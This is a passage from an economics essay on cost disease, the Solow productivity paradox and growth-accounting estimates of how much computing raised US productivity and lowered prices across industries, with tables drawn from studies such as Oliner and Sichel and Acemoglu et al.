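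The inference also depends on wages growing at the same rate in every sector, as in Baumol's model. If professors or nurses got larger raises than other workers, colleges or hospitals could have become more productive without becoming cheaper.

A fall in a sector's relative price is even weaker evidence that computing lowered it, because relative prices can fall for many reasons. Studies that compare industries by how much computing they use come closer to isolating computing's effect on prices.

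### Has cost disease been cured?

In the early 2000s some economists thought that computers had ended Baumol's disease. Triplett and Bosworth (2003) declared in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries* that it "has been cured". US labour productivity had grown only 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about twice as fast after that, and services shared in the acceleration. Compared with 1977–95, productivity growth picked up in 15 of the 22 service industries they studied, so a single booming industry such as retailing could not account for the pickup.

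Triplett and Bosworth attributed much of the growth in services productivity to computing. In a later book, they estimated that service industries accounted for 80% of information technology's contribution to labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001. In *Services Productivity in the United States*, they reported that labour productivity in services had recently grown as fast as in the rest of the economy.

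If that had lasted, services on average would have stopped getting more expensive relative to goods, and the shift of workers into services would have stopped slowing growth. But Baumol's argument concerns industries with slow productivity growth, which include only some services. Fast improvement in wholesaling or telecommunications can raise the average for services even if teaching doesn't improve. Prices in the slow industries kept climbing during the years when Triplett and Bosworth considered the problem cured. From 1997 to 2007, consumer prices rose about 30% overall, while medical care rose about 51% and college tuition about 83%.

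Economy-wide evidence also suggests that the problem shrank but did not disappear. Nordhaus found that the growing share of stagnant industries had lowered overall productivity growth in the second half of the twentieth century. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, measured the effect up to 2019, using data that account for differences in workers' skills. They asked how fast total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown if each of 63 industries had kept its share of the economy from around 1950.

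| Period | Actual TFP growth per year | With industry shares held constant | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.00% | 1.08% | 0.09 points |
| 1959–1969 | 1.10% | 1.30% | 0.21 points |
| 1969–1979 | 0.35% | 0.53% | 0.17 points |
| 1979–1989 | 0.28% | 0.76% | 0.48 points |
| 1989–1999 | 0.50% | 0.84% | 0.34 points |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25% | 0.51% | 0.26 points |
| 2009–2019 | 0.48% | 0.61% | 0.13 points |

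Over the whole period, the shift lowered TFP growth by 0.24 percentage points a year, which they describe as broadly in line with Nordhaus's work. Without it, TFP would have been 18% higher in 2019. The shift lowered labour productivity growth by 0.16 points a year.

The drag was largest in the 1980s and had fallen by almost three-quarters by the 2010s, so Triplett and Bosworth were right that it had eased. But it was still 0.26 points in the decade after 1999, so it's hard to say the problem was cured. The shift toward stagnant industries also can't explain why productivity grew so much more slowly in the 2010s than in the 1960s. With constant industry shares, growth would still have fallen from 1.30% to 0.61% a year, so the slowdown happened almost entirely within industries.

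Duernecker and colleagues expect the drag on productivity growth to stay small. Most of the past effect came from workers leaving the goods sector, which had higher productivity growth and is now only about a fifth of the economy. The future effect depends mainly on how people divide their spending between services that improve quickly and services that improve slowly. In their model, which they fitted to US data and checked against household spending surveys, the two are substitutes. A family that finds theatre tickets too expensive, for example, can watch films at home instead. The model therefore predicts that people will switch away from slow-improving services if they become expensive enough, which keeps those services from dominating the economy.

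This is the opposite of the fixed proportions in the lamps and haircuts example, and the forecast depends on it. The evidence covers two very broad groups of services, and substitution may be easy within some kinds of spending and nearly impossible in others. For example, people can't substitute a streaming subscription for a hip operation. I trust the estimate of the past drag more than the forecast, although the decline since the 1980s is consistent with both.

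Theorists also disagree about long-run growth. Hartwig describes work by Oulton, who showed that growth can speed up as workers move into services if businesses, rather than households, buy those services. An accounting firm whose productivity grows slowly still lowers its clients' costs. Sasaki replied that growth will eventually slow if households buy some of the services directly. Ngai and Pissarides found that adding capital to Baumol's model can produce steady overall growth while workers keep moving between industries.

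### Other reasons why services became expensive and goods became cheap

Baumol's mechanism explains much of the pattern in prices, but other forces could produce parts of it. Each of these forces weakens the link between an industry's price and its productivity.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts the prices of computers and televisions for better quality, which accounts for part of their large fall. Our World in Data's *Price changes in consumer goods and services in the United States* notes that the figures for some services, including medical care, are not adjusted this way, and that researchers who accounted for better results found that some treatments had become cheaper. If a hospital charges 20% more for a new hip that lasts 50% longer, the price per year of use falls by 20%, but an index without the adjustment shows a 20% rise.

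Small errors of this kind add up. If medical care improved by just 1% a year in ways the index missed, its true price rose about 88% from 1997 to 2025, rather than the 148% the index shows. Consumer prices overall rose 101%, so medical care would have become cheaper relative to other goods and services. Hospitals use computers for scans, records and diagnosis, so the index could be missing some of computing's benefits. This seems to me the most serious objection to inferring productivity from prices, at least in medicine. It is less persuasive for childcare, where it's hard to see how the service could have improved so much.

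Regulation can raise prices too. Many US states limit how many children one carer may look after, which makes childcare more expensive and stops nurseries from raising output per worker. A fixed limit raises the price once and, by holding productivity still, can also keep it rising as fast as wages. For the price to rise faster than wages year after year, the rules would have to keep getting stricter or something else would have to push up costs. Housing differs because rent pays partly for land, so where cities restrict building, rents can rise without any change in builders' productivity.

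As people get richer they also spend more on education and health. Higher demand keeps prices up only if suppliers can't expand at the same cost, as when a popular university doesn't increase its class sizes. Demand may well explain why tuition rose much faster than pay until about 2016 and much more slowly afterward. Cost disease alone predicts a steadier path, because lecturers did not suddenly become more productive. Changes in public funding could also explain the pattern.

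For cheap goods, the main rival explanation is imports. Clothing and televisions sold in the United States are largely imported. If a retailer replaces a shirt from a North Carolina factory with an identical one from a lower-wage factory abroad, the price falls even though neither factory has become more productive. Nordhaus's analysis leaves trade out, so it can't separate this effect from technical progress at home. Imports are unlikely to account for most of the fall in television prices, because moving a factory saves labour costs only once, whereas televisions got cheaper in almost every year from 1997 to 2025. For clothing, whose dollar price fell 11% between 1997 and 2005 and then rose 9% over the next twenty years, imports may explain more than technology does.

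## How much computing added to productivity growth

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American offices were filling up with personal computers, yet productivity was growing much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. It matters for prices because US buyers seem to get most of an industry's productivity gains through lower relative prices. If computers did little for productivity, they probably did little to make other things cheaper.

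Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*, a teaching case, collects several estimates of the slowdown in productivity growth after 1973. Edward Denison found that US total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.66% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 0.08% a year from 1973 to 1982. Angus Maddison, using different methods, found that it grew 0.77% a year from 1950 to 1973 and 0.10% a year from 1973 to 1987. He also found slowdowns in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, but not in Britain.

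Productivity growth began to fall sharply in 1973, eight years before the IBM PC went on sale, so the cause of the slump is a separate question from why computers did not visibly revive growth.

### How growth accounting works

Economists usually estimate computing's contribution with growth accounting, a method Solow himself pioneered in 1957. Output grows because firms use more inputs or get more out of them. Using more of an input raises output in proportion to that input's share of income. If computers earn 2% of all income, 10% more computing capital raises output by about 0.2%. For output per hour, the sum is

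growth in output per hour = capital's contribution + labour's income share × growth in workers' skills + TFP growth,

where capital's contribution adds up, over every type of capital, its income share times its growth per hour worked.

Computing adds to productivity growth in two ways. Firms in every industry use computers, software and communications equipment as capital. The industries that produce IT also become more efficient, which raises total factor productivity (TFP) for the whole economy. This second contribution equals TFP growth in those industries times the value of their output relative to the economy's.

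The income share is hard to measure because nobody can observe what an insurer's computers earn. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated it from what a computer has to earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer had to provide a normal return of about 4%, plus 30% to cover depreciation and 34% to cover the yearly fall in computer prices. A $1,000 machine therefore had to earn about $680 that year. They multiplied such rates by the value of all the computers in use, then divided by total income to get computing's income share.

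The table works through an average year between 1996 and 1999, using their shares and growth rates:

| Source | Share of income or output | Yearly growth | Contribution to growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computer hardware | 1.8% | 33.8% per hour worked | 0.61 points |
| Use of software | 2.4% | 10.9% per hour worked | 0.26 points |
| Use of communications equipment | 2.1% | 4.9% per hour worked | 0.10 points |
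| Efficiency gains in making computers | 1.3% | 16.3% (TFP) | 0.21 points |
| Efficiency gains in making chips | 0.9% | 45.0% (TFP) | 0.41 points |

Computing's contributions add up to 1.59 percentage points a year. Oliner and Sichel, who calculated each year separately, got 1.57. Output per hour grew 2.66% a year over this period, so computing accounted for 59% of the growth. TFP in all other industries added 0.62 points, better-qualified workers 0.31 and other kinds of capital 0.16.

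The chipmakers' 45% is inferred from prices. If chip prices plunge while input prices hold steady, manufacturers must be getting more out of their inputs to stay in business. The 1997–98 economic crises in Asia and Latin America could also have lowered chip prices by weakening demand. But Intel's profit margin averaged 25% in 1996–99, up from 20% in 1990–95, which suggests that efficiency was the main cause.

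A more serious limitation is that the method assumes computers earn a normal return. If a firm buys a thousand laptops and leaves half of them unused, the calculation still counts a contribution from all of them, and the waste appears as lower TFP. The figures for the use of IT therefore show what computers would have added if firms had, on average, earned a normal return on them.

### The rise and fall of computing's contribution

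Oliner and Sichel concluded in 1994 that computers' small contribution to growth seemed paradoxical only because expectations were unrealistic. From 1974 to 1990, the stock of computer hardware grew 31.4% a year, but hardware accounted for only about 1.0% of income, so it added just 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth.

Byrne and colleagues later extended these calculations to 2012:

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
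|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 1.56% | 3.06% | 1.56% |
| From using IT | 0.41 points | 0.78 points | 0.36 points |
| From producing IT | 0.36 points | 0.72 points | 0.28 points |
| Total from IT | 0.77 points | 1.50 points | 0.64 points |
| From TFP in all other industries | 0.13 points | 0.90 points | 0.06 points |

Over the 38 years, computing raised output per hour by about 42%, close to half of its total growth. If pay had kept pace with productivity, this gain would have cut the hours of work needed for an average purchase by about 29%. This is probably an upper limit, because without cheap computers firms would have spent some of the money on other useful equipment.

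Computing accounted for about half of the revival in productivity growth in the late 1990s. After 1995, the contribution from IT rose by 0.73 percentage points, and total factor productivity growth in other industries rose by 0.77 points. Both gains disappeared after 2004.

The contribution of computer production to productivity growth fell partly because factories moved abroad. As a share of US business output, production of computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000. American firms could still buy the cheaper machines, so this part of the decline is weak evidence of how much cheap computing helped them.

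Other researchers got different figures for the late 1990s:

| Study | Earlier contribution of computer hardware to output growth | Later contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Whelan | 0.37 points (1980–95) | 0.82 points (1996–98) |
| Oliner and Sichel | 0.27 points (1974–95) | 0.58 points (1996–98) |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 0.17 points (1974–95) | 0.36 points (1996–98) |
| Kiley | −0.34 points (1974–84) | −0.27 points (1985–98) |

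Most of the differences come from definitions. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh count the services that people get from their own homes and durable goods as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total. They also assume that new machines take a year to become productive. Karl Whelan assumes that a computer stays fully productive until its owner scraps it, while Oliner and Sichel assume that it loses some usefulness with age. Despite these differences, all three found that the contribution roughly doubled. Michael Kiley's figures are negative because he counts the disruption that new computers cause, which matters for the delay explanation below.

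Jorgenson also estimated IT's contribution to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. According to Reed College, IT added 0.06 percentage points a year in 1948–73, 0.19 in 1973–90, 0.25 in 1990–95 and 0.50 in 1995–99. Everything else contributed 0.86, 0.06, −0.01 and 0.25 over the same periods. IT's contribution therefore tripled after 1973, but total TFP growth still fell because the contribution from everything else dropped by much more.

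### What happened after 2012

Byrne and Corrado estimated in 2017 that IT could add as much as 1.4 points a year to growth in US output per hour, more than twice its contribution in 2004–12. Their figure describes a steady state, in which the economy has fully adjusted and IT prices keep falling at the same rate relative to other prices. In that case the contribution is

Computing's contribution to yearly productivity growth can be calculated as the sum of two terms. The first is the ratio of IT income to labour income, multiplied by the yearly fall in IT prices. The second is IT's share of final output, multiplied by the yearly fall in the prices of the IT that the country produces.

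IT income, which includes what firms pay for services such as cloud computing, came to 11.3% of labour income. With prices falling almost 10% a year, the first part adds 1.1 percentage points. The second part is smaller, at 0.3 points, because US IT production is now mostly software and services, whose prices fall more slowly, at about 5.75% a year.

The estimate is higher than earlier ones mainly because Byrne and Corrado used their own price indexes, which fall much faster than the official ones, and counted the IT services that firms buy as well as the equipment they own. Without those services, IT income would be 7.7% of labour income instead of 11.3%, and the total contribution would be about a quarter lower.

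However, an economy can fall well short of its steady state for years. IT investment had been flat as a share of GDP since 2010, and a contribution of 1.4 points would have accounted for almost all of the growth in business output per hour in 2004–12. The 1.4-point figure is better read as an estimate of what cheap computing could add under favourable conditions than as a measurement of what it did add.

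The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides the most recent official estimates. They cover only the use of IT, not its production:

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| From information processing equipment | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| From software and artistic works | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
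| Growth in the stock of computers | 28.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Growth in the stock of software | 13.9% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 9.6% |

The equipment figures also include medical instruments and photocopiers. Even so, the contribution from hardware has almost disappeared, and software has replaced part of it. Firms had been shifting their spending toward software for years. Byrne and Corrado note that equipment and related services made up 65% of IT investment in 1995, but software made up nearly 60% by 2015. Because software prices fall more slowly than hardware prices, that shift alone slows the average fall in IT prices.

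Investment in information processing equipment added 0.37 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). These figures differ from the measures above because they count equipment when firms buy it, while any effect on productivity comes later, when firms use it. If a firm buys $1 billion of servers in December, the purchase counts as investment that year even if nobody switches them on until spring. If the servers are imported, their value is also subtracted elsewhere in the GDP accounts.

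So far, productivity growth has not visibly jumped in the economy as a whole. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average rate since 1987.

### Computing's shrinking share of income

Computing's share of income is the trend that matters most for other prices. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data to trace the share of US private-business income that goes to IT. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though firms use vastly more computing than they did in 2000.

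The larger IT's share of income, the more the economy saves when IT prices fall. When IT's share was 4.3%, a 10% fall in its price saved the economy about 0.43% of its costs. At 3.0%, the same fall saves 0.30%. IT prices also began to fall more slowly. Byrne and Corrado estimate that IT investment goods became about 14% cheaper each year relative to other prices in 1994–2004, but only 9% cheaper in 2008–14. Both changes reduced computing's contribution to productivity growth.

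Economists would expect computing's falling share of spending if the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is below one. For example, if computing becomes 10% cheaper and firms respond by using 5% more of it, their spending on it falls by about 5%. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes the trend to price falls outweighing the spread of computers. The same reasoning underlies predictions of modest gains from AI in growth models where the slowest tasks limit output.

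However, the share alone can't establish the elasticity, because new uses for computers, such as websites and office networks, raise the share. They probably explain why it rose in the late 1990s, even though computing prices fell faster then than later. The share's later fall therefore probably reflects both an elasticity below one and new uses arriving more slowly, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

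The estimated share depends on what economists count. Oliner and Sichel's shares for hardware, software and communications equipment add up to 6.3% of income in 1996–99, well above Jones and Tonetti's peak of 4.3%. The direction of change is more reliable than the level, since both studies found that the share rose in the 1990s, and Byrne and Corrado also found that it had edged down since the mid-2000s.

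Cloud computing could have hidden some of firms' IT spending. The IT services that US industries bought from IT producers rose by 1.2% of GDP from 1995 to 2014, almost as much as the share that Jones and Tonetti measured has fallen since 2000. But the two can't simply be added together, because a cloud provider is itself a private business, so its servers in the United States already count as IT capital, whoever rents them. The series leaves out any servers abroad and the rest of the customer's bill, such as the pay of the provider's engineers.

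Most business software is custom-made, either by outside programmers or by a firm's own staff. No price index covers it, so government statisticians estimate its price partly from the price of packaged software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts some in-house software as research and development, so a narrow measure of IT income may miss it.

Adding these items would probably make the fall in the share smaller, and a broad enough definition might remove it. But much of the added spending pays programmers and consultants, whose work has not become cheaper the way chips have. The narrower series is therefore better for estimating the value of a fall in the price of computation. Its data come from a 2024 release, so they don't include the 2025 surge in equipment spending, which may have raised the share again.

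### Was computing's share simply too small?

The low share explains very well why computers were hard to see in the statistics of 1987. Later evidence supports this explanation, because computing's contribution rose when the share rose in the late 1990s.

People tend to overestimate the economic effect of a technology they see everywhere. Online shopping was the most talked-about use of computers in 1999, but it added little to productivity growth. Oliner and Sichel took a high estimate of US online sales that year, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the cost. The saving was about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, that added much less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

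The small share can't explain why productivity slowed after 1973, though. Denison's estimate of TFP growth fell by about 1.6 percentage points, about five times what hardware was adding to output growth. Oliner and Sichel say their method attributes the slowdown to a mysterious fall in TFP growth, which they don't try to explain.

### Did statisticians miss the gains?

Hal Varian of Google has argued that US productivity figures miss much of what technology companies produce. This could happen because measured productivity growth is too low whenever a price index overstates price growth.

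Byrne and Corrado replaced the official IT prices with their own, which raised measured growth in output per hour by 0.22 percentage points a year in 2004–14. Growth in output per hour fell by 1.5 points after 2004, so the correction could account for at most 15% of the slowdown. It probably accounts for less, because official indexes already understated the yearly fall in IT prices by 4.8 points in 1994–2004, compared with 5.8 points in 2004–14.

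The correction also makes part of the puzzle harder to solve. If server prices fell much faster than official figures show, firms that bought servers acquired much more computing power than the statistics record. Growth accounting then attributes another 0.4 to 0.6 points of growth a year to computers. But output growth rises by only 0.22 points, so growth in the remaining TFP has to be even lower than official figures suggest.

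Errors in other prices could matter more than errors in IT prices. Medical care may have improved in ways the indexes miss, and free online services don't count as consumer spending. But an error can explain a slowdown only if it grows. If statisticians missed 0.5 percentage points of growth every year both before and after 2004, true growth slowed by as much as measured growth did. Mismeasurement could therefore hide a large benefit from computing without explaining why the benefit seems to have shrunk.

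### Did firms need time to reorganise?

Computers may have raised productivity only after firms changed how they worked. *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) lists this among the main explanations of the productivity paradox and associates it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the "productivity J-curve" because measured productivity dips at first and then climbs.

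Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who process 1,000 claims a day. It buys new software, and ten clerks spend a year redesigning the work around it while the other 90 process 900 claims a day. Measured productivity falls 10%. The next year all 100 clerks process 1,200 claims a day, and measured productivity rises by a third. Statisticians counted the ten clerks' wages as a cost but didn't count the new system of work as an investment, so they understate productivity growth during the redesign and overstate it afterwards.

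Computers could plausibly have taken years to raise productivity, since the steam engine and the electric motor both took decades to deliver large savings. The early history of computers also fits a delay. Productivity growth rose sharply about 14 years after the IBM PC went on sale, and total factor productivity growth in industries that don't produce IT rose from 0.13% to 0.90% a year.

Kiley built a similar idea into his estimates. In his model, installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, and in the 1980s and 1990s the disruption subtracted more from growth than the existing computers added. He predicted that once the boom in computer investment ended, computers would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Oliner and Sichel doubted this because mature computer systems still need training, support and repairs, so these costs would continue after the boom.

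Evidence from the years since then weakens the delay explanation. Growth in the stock of computers slowed from 28.6% a year in the 1990s to 5.8% in 2007–19. If firms' spending on reorganisation slowed with it, they should have seen the benefits in 2007–19. Instead TFP grew only 0.6% a year, less than half as fast as in 2000–07. The J-curve explanation could still hold if firms kept increasing their spending on reorganisation, perhaps to move their work to the cloud, while buying fewer machines. Official statistics can't rule that out, because they leave out most of that spending. The 2008 financial crisis may also have held back gains.

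Computing could bring a second wave of productivity growth. Byrne and colleagues cite Syverson's point that electrification brought roughly a decade of fast productivity growth, then a slowdown, then another pickup. TFP growth recovered to 1.0% a year in 2019–25, but the pandemic distorted productivity in several of those years, so it's too early to credit computing.

### Did the gains never come, or did they run out?

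Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic, argued in 1999 that computers had raised productivity only in the industry that made them. He attributed the rest of the acceleration in productivity growth to the economic boom, because workers produce more per hour when they are busy. After the government revised its data, his estimate of the lasting acceleration rose to about 0.5 percentage points. Computer makers accounted for 0.3 points of that, so by his own method some of the gain had come from elsewhere.

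The boom ended in 2001, but output per hour grew 2.7% a year in 2000–07, faster than in the 1990s, and total factor productivity growth rose from 0.9% to 1.3%. A temporary boom can't explain gains that continued for years after it ended. Productivity did rise outside the computer industry, although computing may not have caused all of the gains.

Gordon's later argument, that the boost from IT lasted only about a decade, has held up better. In 2013 Byrne and colleagues agreed that IT's contribution had dropped but thought it could recover, because chips were still improving quickly. They projected growth in output per hour of 1.8% a year, or about 2.5% if faster progress in IT spread to other industries. Growth was 2.2% a year in 2019–25, between the two projections. But information processing equipment added only 0.1 percentage points in 2024, down from 0.5 in the 1990s, so the recovery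 did not come from hardware. Software contributed more, but not enough to explain all of the improvement.

Expensive computing is unlikely to have caused the slowdown in productivity growth. Hampton points out that productivity growth slowed across the economy around 2008, while computing kept getting cheaper quickly until about 2015. Firms were not slow to adopt new technology either, as 53% of UK businesses bought cloud services in 2020. She suspects that growth was limited by the other things computers need, including software, energy, networks and staff who can use them well, most of which did not become thousands of times cheaper.

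## Whether industries that used more computing became cheaper

If cheaper computing lowered other prices, prices should have risen more slowly in industries that used a lot of it. The expected difference is small. Suppose computing makes up 5% of an insurer's costs and 1% of a furniture maker's. If computing gets 20% cheaper in a year, the insurer's costs fall 1% and the furniture maker's fall 0.2%. If both pass all their savings on to customers, insurance prices should grow 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than furniture prices, before counting any gain in productivity. A jump in the price of timber could easily obscure computing's effect.

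Few economists have tested whether industries that used more computing became cheaper relative to others. Most have compared the industries' productivity instead, which is indirect evidence about prices. However, Nordhaus found that US buyers received nearly all of an industry's productivity gains through lower relative prices.

### Did heavy users of computing become more productive?

The best-known evidence that they did comes from the late 1990s. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, compared productivity growth in 61 US industries before and after 1995. Growth picked up in 38 of them, and in eight of the ten broad sectors they belong to. These are the largest of the ten:

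| Sector | Yearly growth in output per worker, 1987–95 | 1995–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods manufacturing | 3.97% | 6.47% | +2.50 points |
| Retail trade | 0.97% | 3.03% | +2.06 points |
| Nondurable goods manufacturing | 1.48% | 3.31% | +1.84 points |
| Wholesale trade | 3.23% | 4.22% | +0.98 points |
| Services | 0.39% | 1.24% | +0.85 points |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 2.33% | 2.88% | +0.54 points |

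Stiroh ranked industries by the share of their capital services that came from computers, software and communications equipment. An industry's capital services are roughly what it would cost to rent all its equipment and buildings. Productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster in the heavy users of IT than in other industries, and it hardly sped up among the light users.

Stiroh did not look at prices. If heavy users of computers had passed on to buyers all of their extra percentage point of annual growth in output per worker, their prices would have fallen about 4% relative to other prices in four years. The true effect was probably smaller, because firms have to pay for the extra machines that raise output per worker.

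He also could not fully rule out that firms bought computers because they expected to grow. He argues that the timing makes this less likely. Industries that invested heavily in IT in the early 1990s had the largest gains later, and no other major input predicted later gains so consistently. If firms were simply preparing for good years, they should have bought more of other inputs too. This argument is reasonable, but an industry with unusually good managers might buy computers early and also improve for other reasons.

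Studies of individual firms also suggest that the gains take time. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers added significantly to output at 367 large US firms between 1988 and 1992. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity* (2000), they found gains two to five times as large over seven years as over one. If the gains take that long, the four years after 1995 that Stiroh studied might be too short to show the full benefit, and productivity in industries that used computers heavily should have kept growing faster than in others after 2000.

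### How much came from the computer makers themselves?

Computer makers use a lot of computers, and their prices fall very fast. Any comparison of industries that includes them will therefore link heavy use of computing with fast productivity growth and falling prices, even if computing had no such effect in other industries.

In *Measuring Manufacturing*, Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015) calculated how much the computer and electronics industry affects the growth figures for US manufacturing. They added up the real growth of manufacturing industries from 1997 to 2007, weighting each by its share of value added (sales minus purchases from other firms). Manufacturing grew 3.6% a year, compared with 2.9% for the whole economy. Without computers and electronic products, it grew 1.2% a year.

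The computer industry made up only 10% to 13% of manufacturing, but its real output grew 22% a year, which added more than two percentage points to annual manufacturing growth. The next-fastest industry, petroleum and coal products, grew less than 5% a year, and seven industries shrank. Excluding the computer industry, manufacturing output was about 5% lower in 2011 than in 2000.

Oregon had the fastest manufacturing growth in the country, at 15.1% a year. Excluding computers and electronics, its manufacturing grew 1.1% a year and ranked 25th.

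Quality adjustment accounts for most of this growth. The official price index for microprocessors fell 52% a year between 1997 and 2011, so a factory whose sales stayed level in dollars would appear to double its output every year. Houseman told fedgazette, a publication of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that an error in such adjustments could distort the figures for manufacturing and even for GDP. The chips did improve, but the growth figures mostly reflect better product design and don't measure how using computers affected makers of tyres or cereal.

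### Prices in computer-heavy factories

In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) examined what differences between industries remain when computer makers are left out. They followed 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and ranked them by the share of their investment spending that went to computers, averaged over 1977 to 2007. They then measured how far industries with a high share drew ahead of the rest in each year after 1980.

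When computer makers are included, an industry one standard deviation above the average in computer investment (a typical gap between industries) gained about 10% in output per worker every decade relative to the average industry. Without computer makers, the advantage peaked at a few per cent in the late 1990s and had disappeared by 2009. This matches Stiroh's findings for the late 1990s but contradicts the idea that the benefits kept growing.

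Measuring IT with older or newer computer investment figures gave much the same result. A survey of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, gave a more favourable one. Industries that used more of these technologies had faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, though that advantage also stopped growing after 1999.

"Return of the Solow Paradox?" (Acemoglu et al., 2014) reports, as its most surprising result, that output in computer-heavy industries shrank relative to the rest of manufacturing from the 1990s on. Productivity rose there only because employment fell even faster. If computers had cut costs, these industries should have been able to lower their prices and sell more.

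They also compared prices directly in an appendix and found that, over the three decades, output prices in computer-heavy industries did not fall relative to those in the rest of manufacturing. This is the most direct industry evidence on whether computing made other goods cheaper, and it suggests that it did not.

In these industries, revenue and measured quantity both fell relative to the rest, and none of the obvious explanations fits all of the facts. If customers barely respond to lower prices, an industry's revenue can fall when its prices do, but the quantity it sells should not. If computers improved products in ways that the price indexes missed, that could hide a fall in prices and make output look too low, but it would not reduce revenue.

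Import competition could explain why both fell, and the comparison does not control for it. But cheap imports should also push prices down, which makes it harder to explain why prices did not fall, unless the surviving American factories moved to more expensive products.

Another weakness of the study is that computers' share of investment is a rough guide to how much computing matters to an industry. A clothing firm that buys few machines of any kind can have a high share after replacing its office computers. Among the industries covered by the technology survey, the two measures of IT use were uncorrelated, so industries that were "IT-intensive" on one measure were often not on the other.

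Manufacturing also accounts for only a small share of computer use. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, ranked 34 US sectors by computer use and found that services accounted for more than 75% of computer input. If computing lowered prices mostly in banking, telecommunications and retailing, a study of factories would miss the effect.

Even so, the result is probably not just noise. A price gap of 0.3 percentage points a year would add up to about 6% over 20 years. If computing had a clear effect on the prices of manufactured goods, some sign of it should have appeared over three decades.

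### Regressing prices on IT spending

Raffestin's (2011) master's thesis, *ICT spending and inflation at the sectorial level*, tried to estimate the effect of computing on prices both in manufacturing and in other industries. It used data from 1980 to 2005 on 24 industries each in the United States and the Netherlands. He chose these countries partly because earlier work had found that computing raised productivity there, so the results may not apply to countries where it did not.

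He estimated the effect of cheaper computers on costs separately from the effect of higher productivity.

To measure the cost effect, he calculated how much falling IT prices had reduced each industry's costs, then multiplied by 42%, the share of cost savings he estimated was passed on to prices. By this estimate, falling IT prices lowered US inflation by about 0.13 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2000. Including the savings industries made when their suppliers' costs fell raised the figure to about 0.18 points. The effects were largest in finance (0.61 points) and in post and telecommunications (0.55 points).

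To estimate the productivity effect, he compared prices with each industry's IT investment over the previous five years, as a share of its value added. An industry that had invested 20% of value added instead of 10% had prices about 5% lower, after allowing for its costs. The relationship was strongest in 1995–2000 and absent before 1995, which matches the timing of the productivity revival. Including this effect, he estimated the total for 1995–2000 at 0.24 points a year.

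The direct effect is the more reliable of the two estimates because it is mostly arithmetic, with costs weighted by their shares. Its weakest part is the 42% pass-through, which Raffestin thinks may be too low because he had to use each industry's total costs instead of its cost per unit. If an industry doubles its output, its total costs rise a lot even though its price may not change. If pass-through were nearly complete, as Nordhaus found, the direct effect before counting suppliers would be about 0.3 points a year instead of 0.13.

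The estimates of the productivity effect are much less reliable. The same 10-point difference in IT investment went with prices about 2.5% to 30% lower, depending on which other factors he controlled for. Some versions used more than 1,000 observations and others about 100. When he left out the industries that produce IT, the effect had the expected sign in four of six versions.

If IT investment lowers prices by raising productivity, it should go with higher total factor productivity (TFP), but in his data it went with lower TFP. He argues that standard TFP figures already subtract what computers contribute as capital, and when he calculated TFP without separating IT from other capital, the relationship turned positive. Another possibility is that firms were still adjusting. Basu and Fernald, in *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology*, found that US industries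 that use IT gain TFP only after a long lag and may lose some at first, as in the J-curve.

Larger studies mostly build the price effect into a model instead of testing it. In *The Sectoral Impact of the Digitisation of the Economy*, a report for the European Commission, Saam, Niebel and Schulte (2017) studied how cheaper IT affects employment in 14 industries in 12 countries, including by lowering prices and so increasing sales. They noted that few researchers had studied this channel.

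This calculation follows a 2016 OECD study, which works out the effect on prices from cost shares and subtracts whatever firms keep as extra profit. It gives a sensible estimate of how much prices should have fallen, but it is not evidence that they did.

### Banks, supermarkets and online shops

Some researchers have studied one technology in one industry, which makes the effect of computing easier to identify. Finance is among the hardest industries to study because nobody has a good measure of how much a bank produces. Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, instead used financial firms' demand for mainframes, the large central computers of the time. How much more computing a firm buys when the price falls shows how much the extra computing is worth to it.

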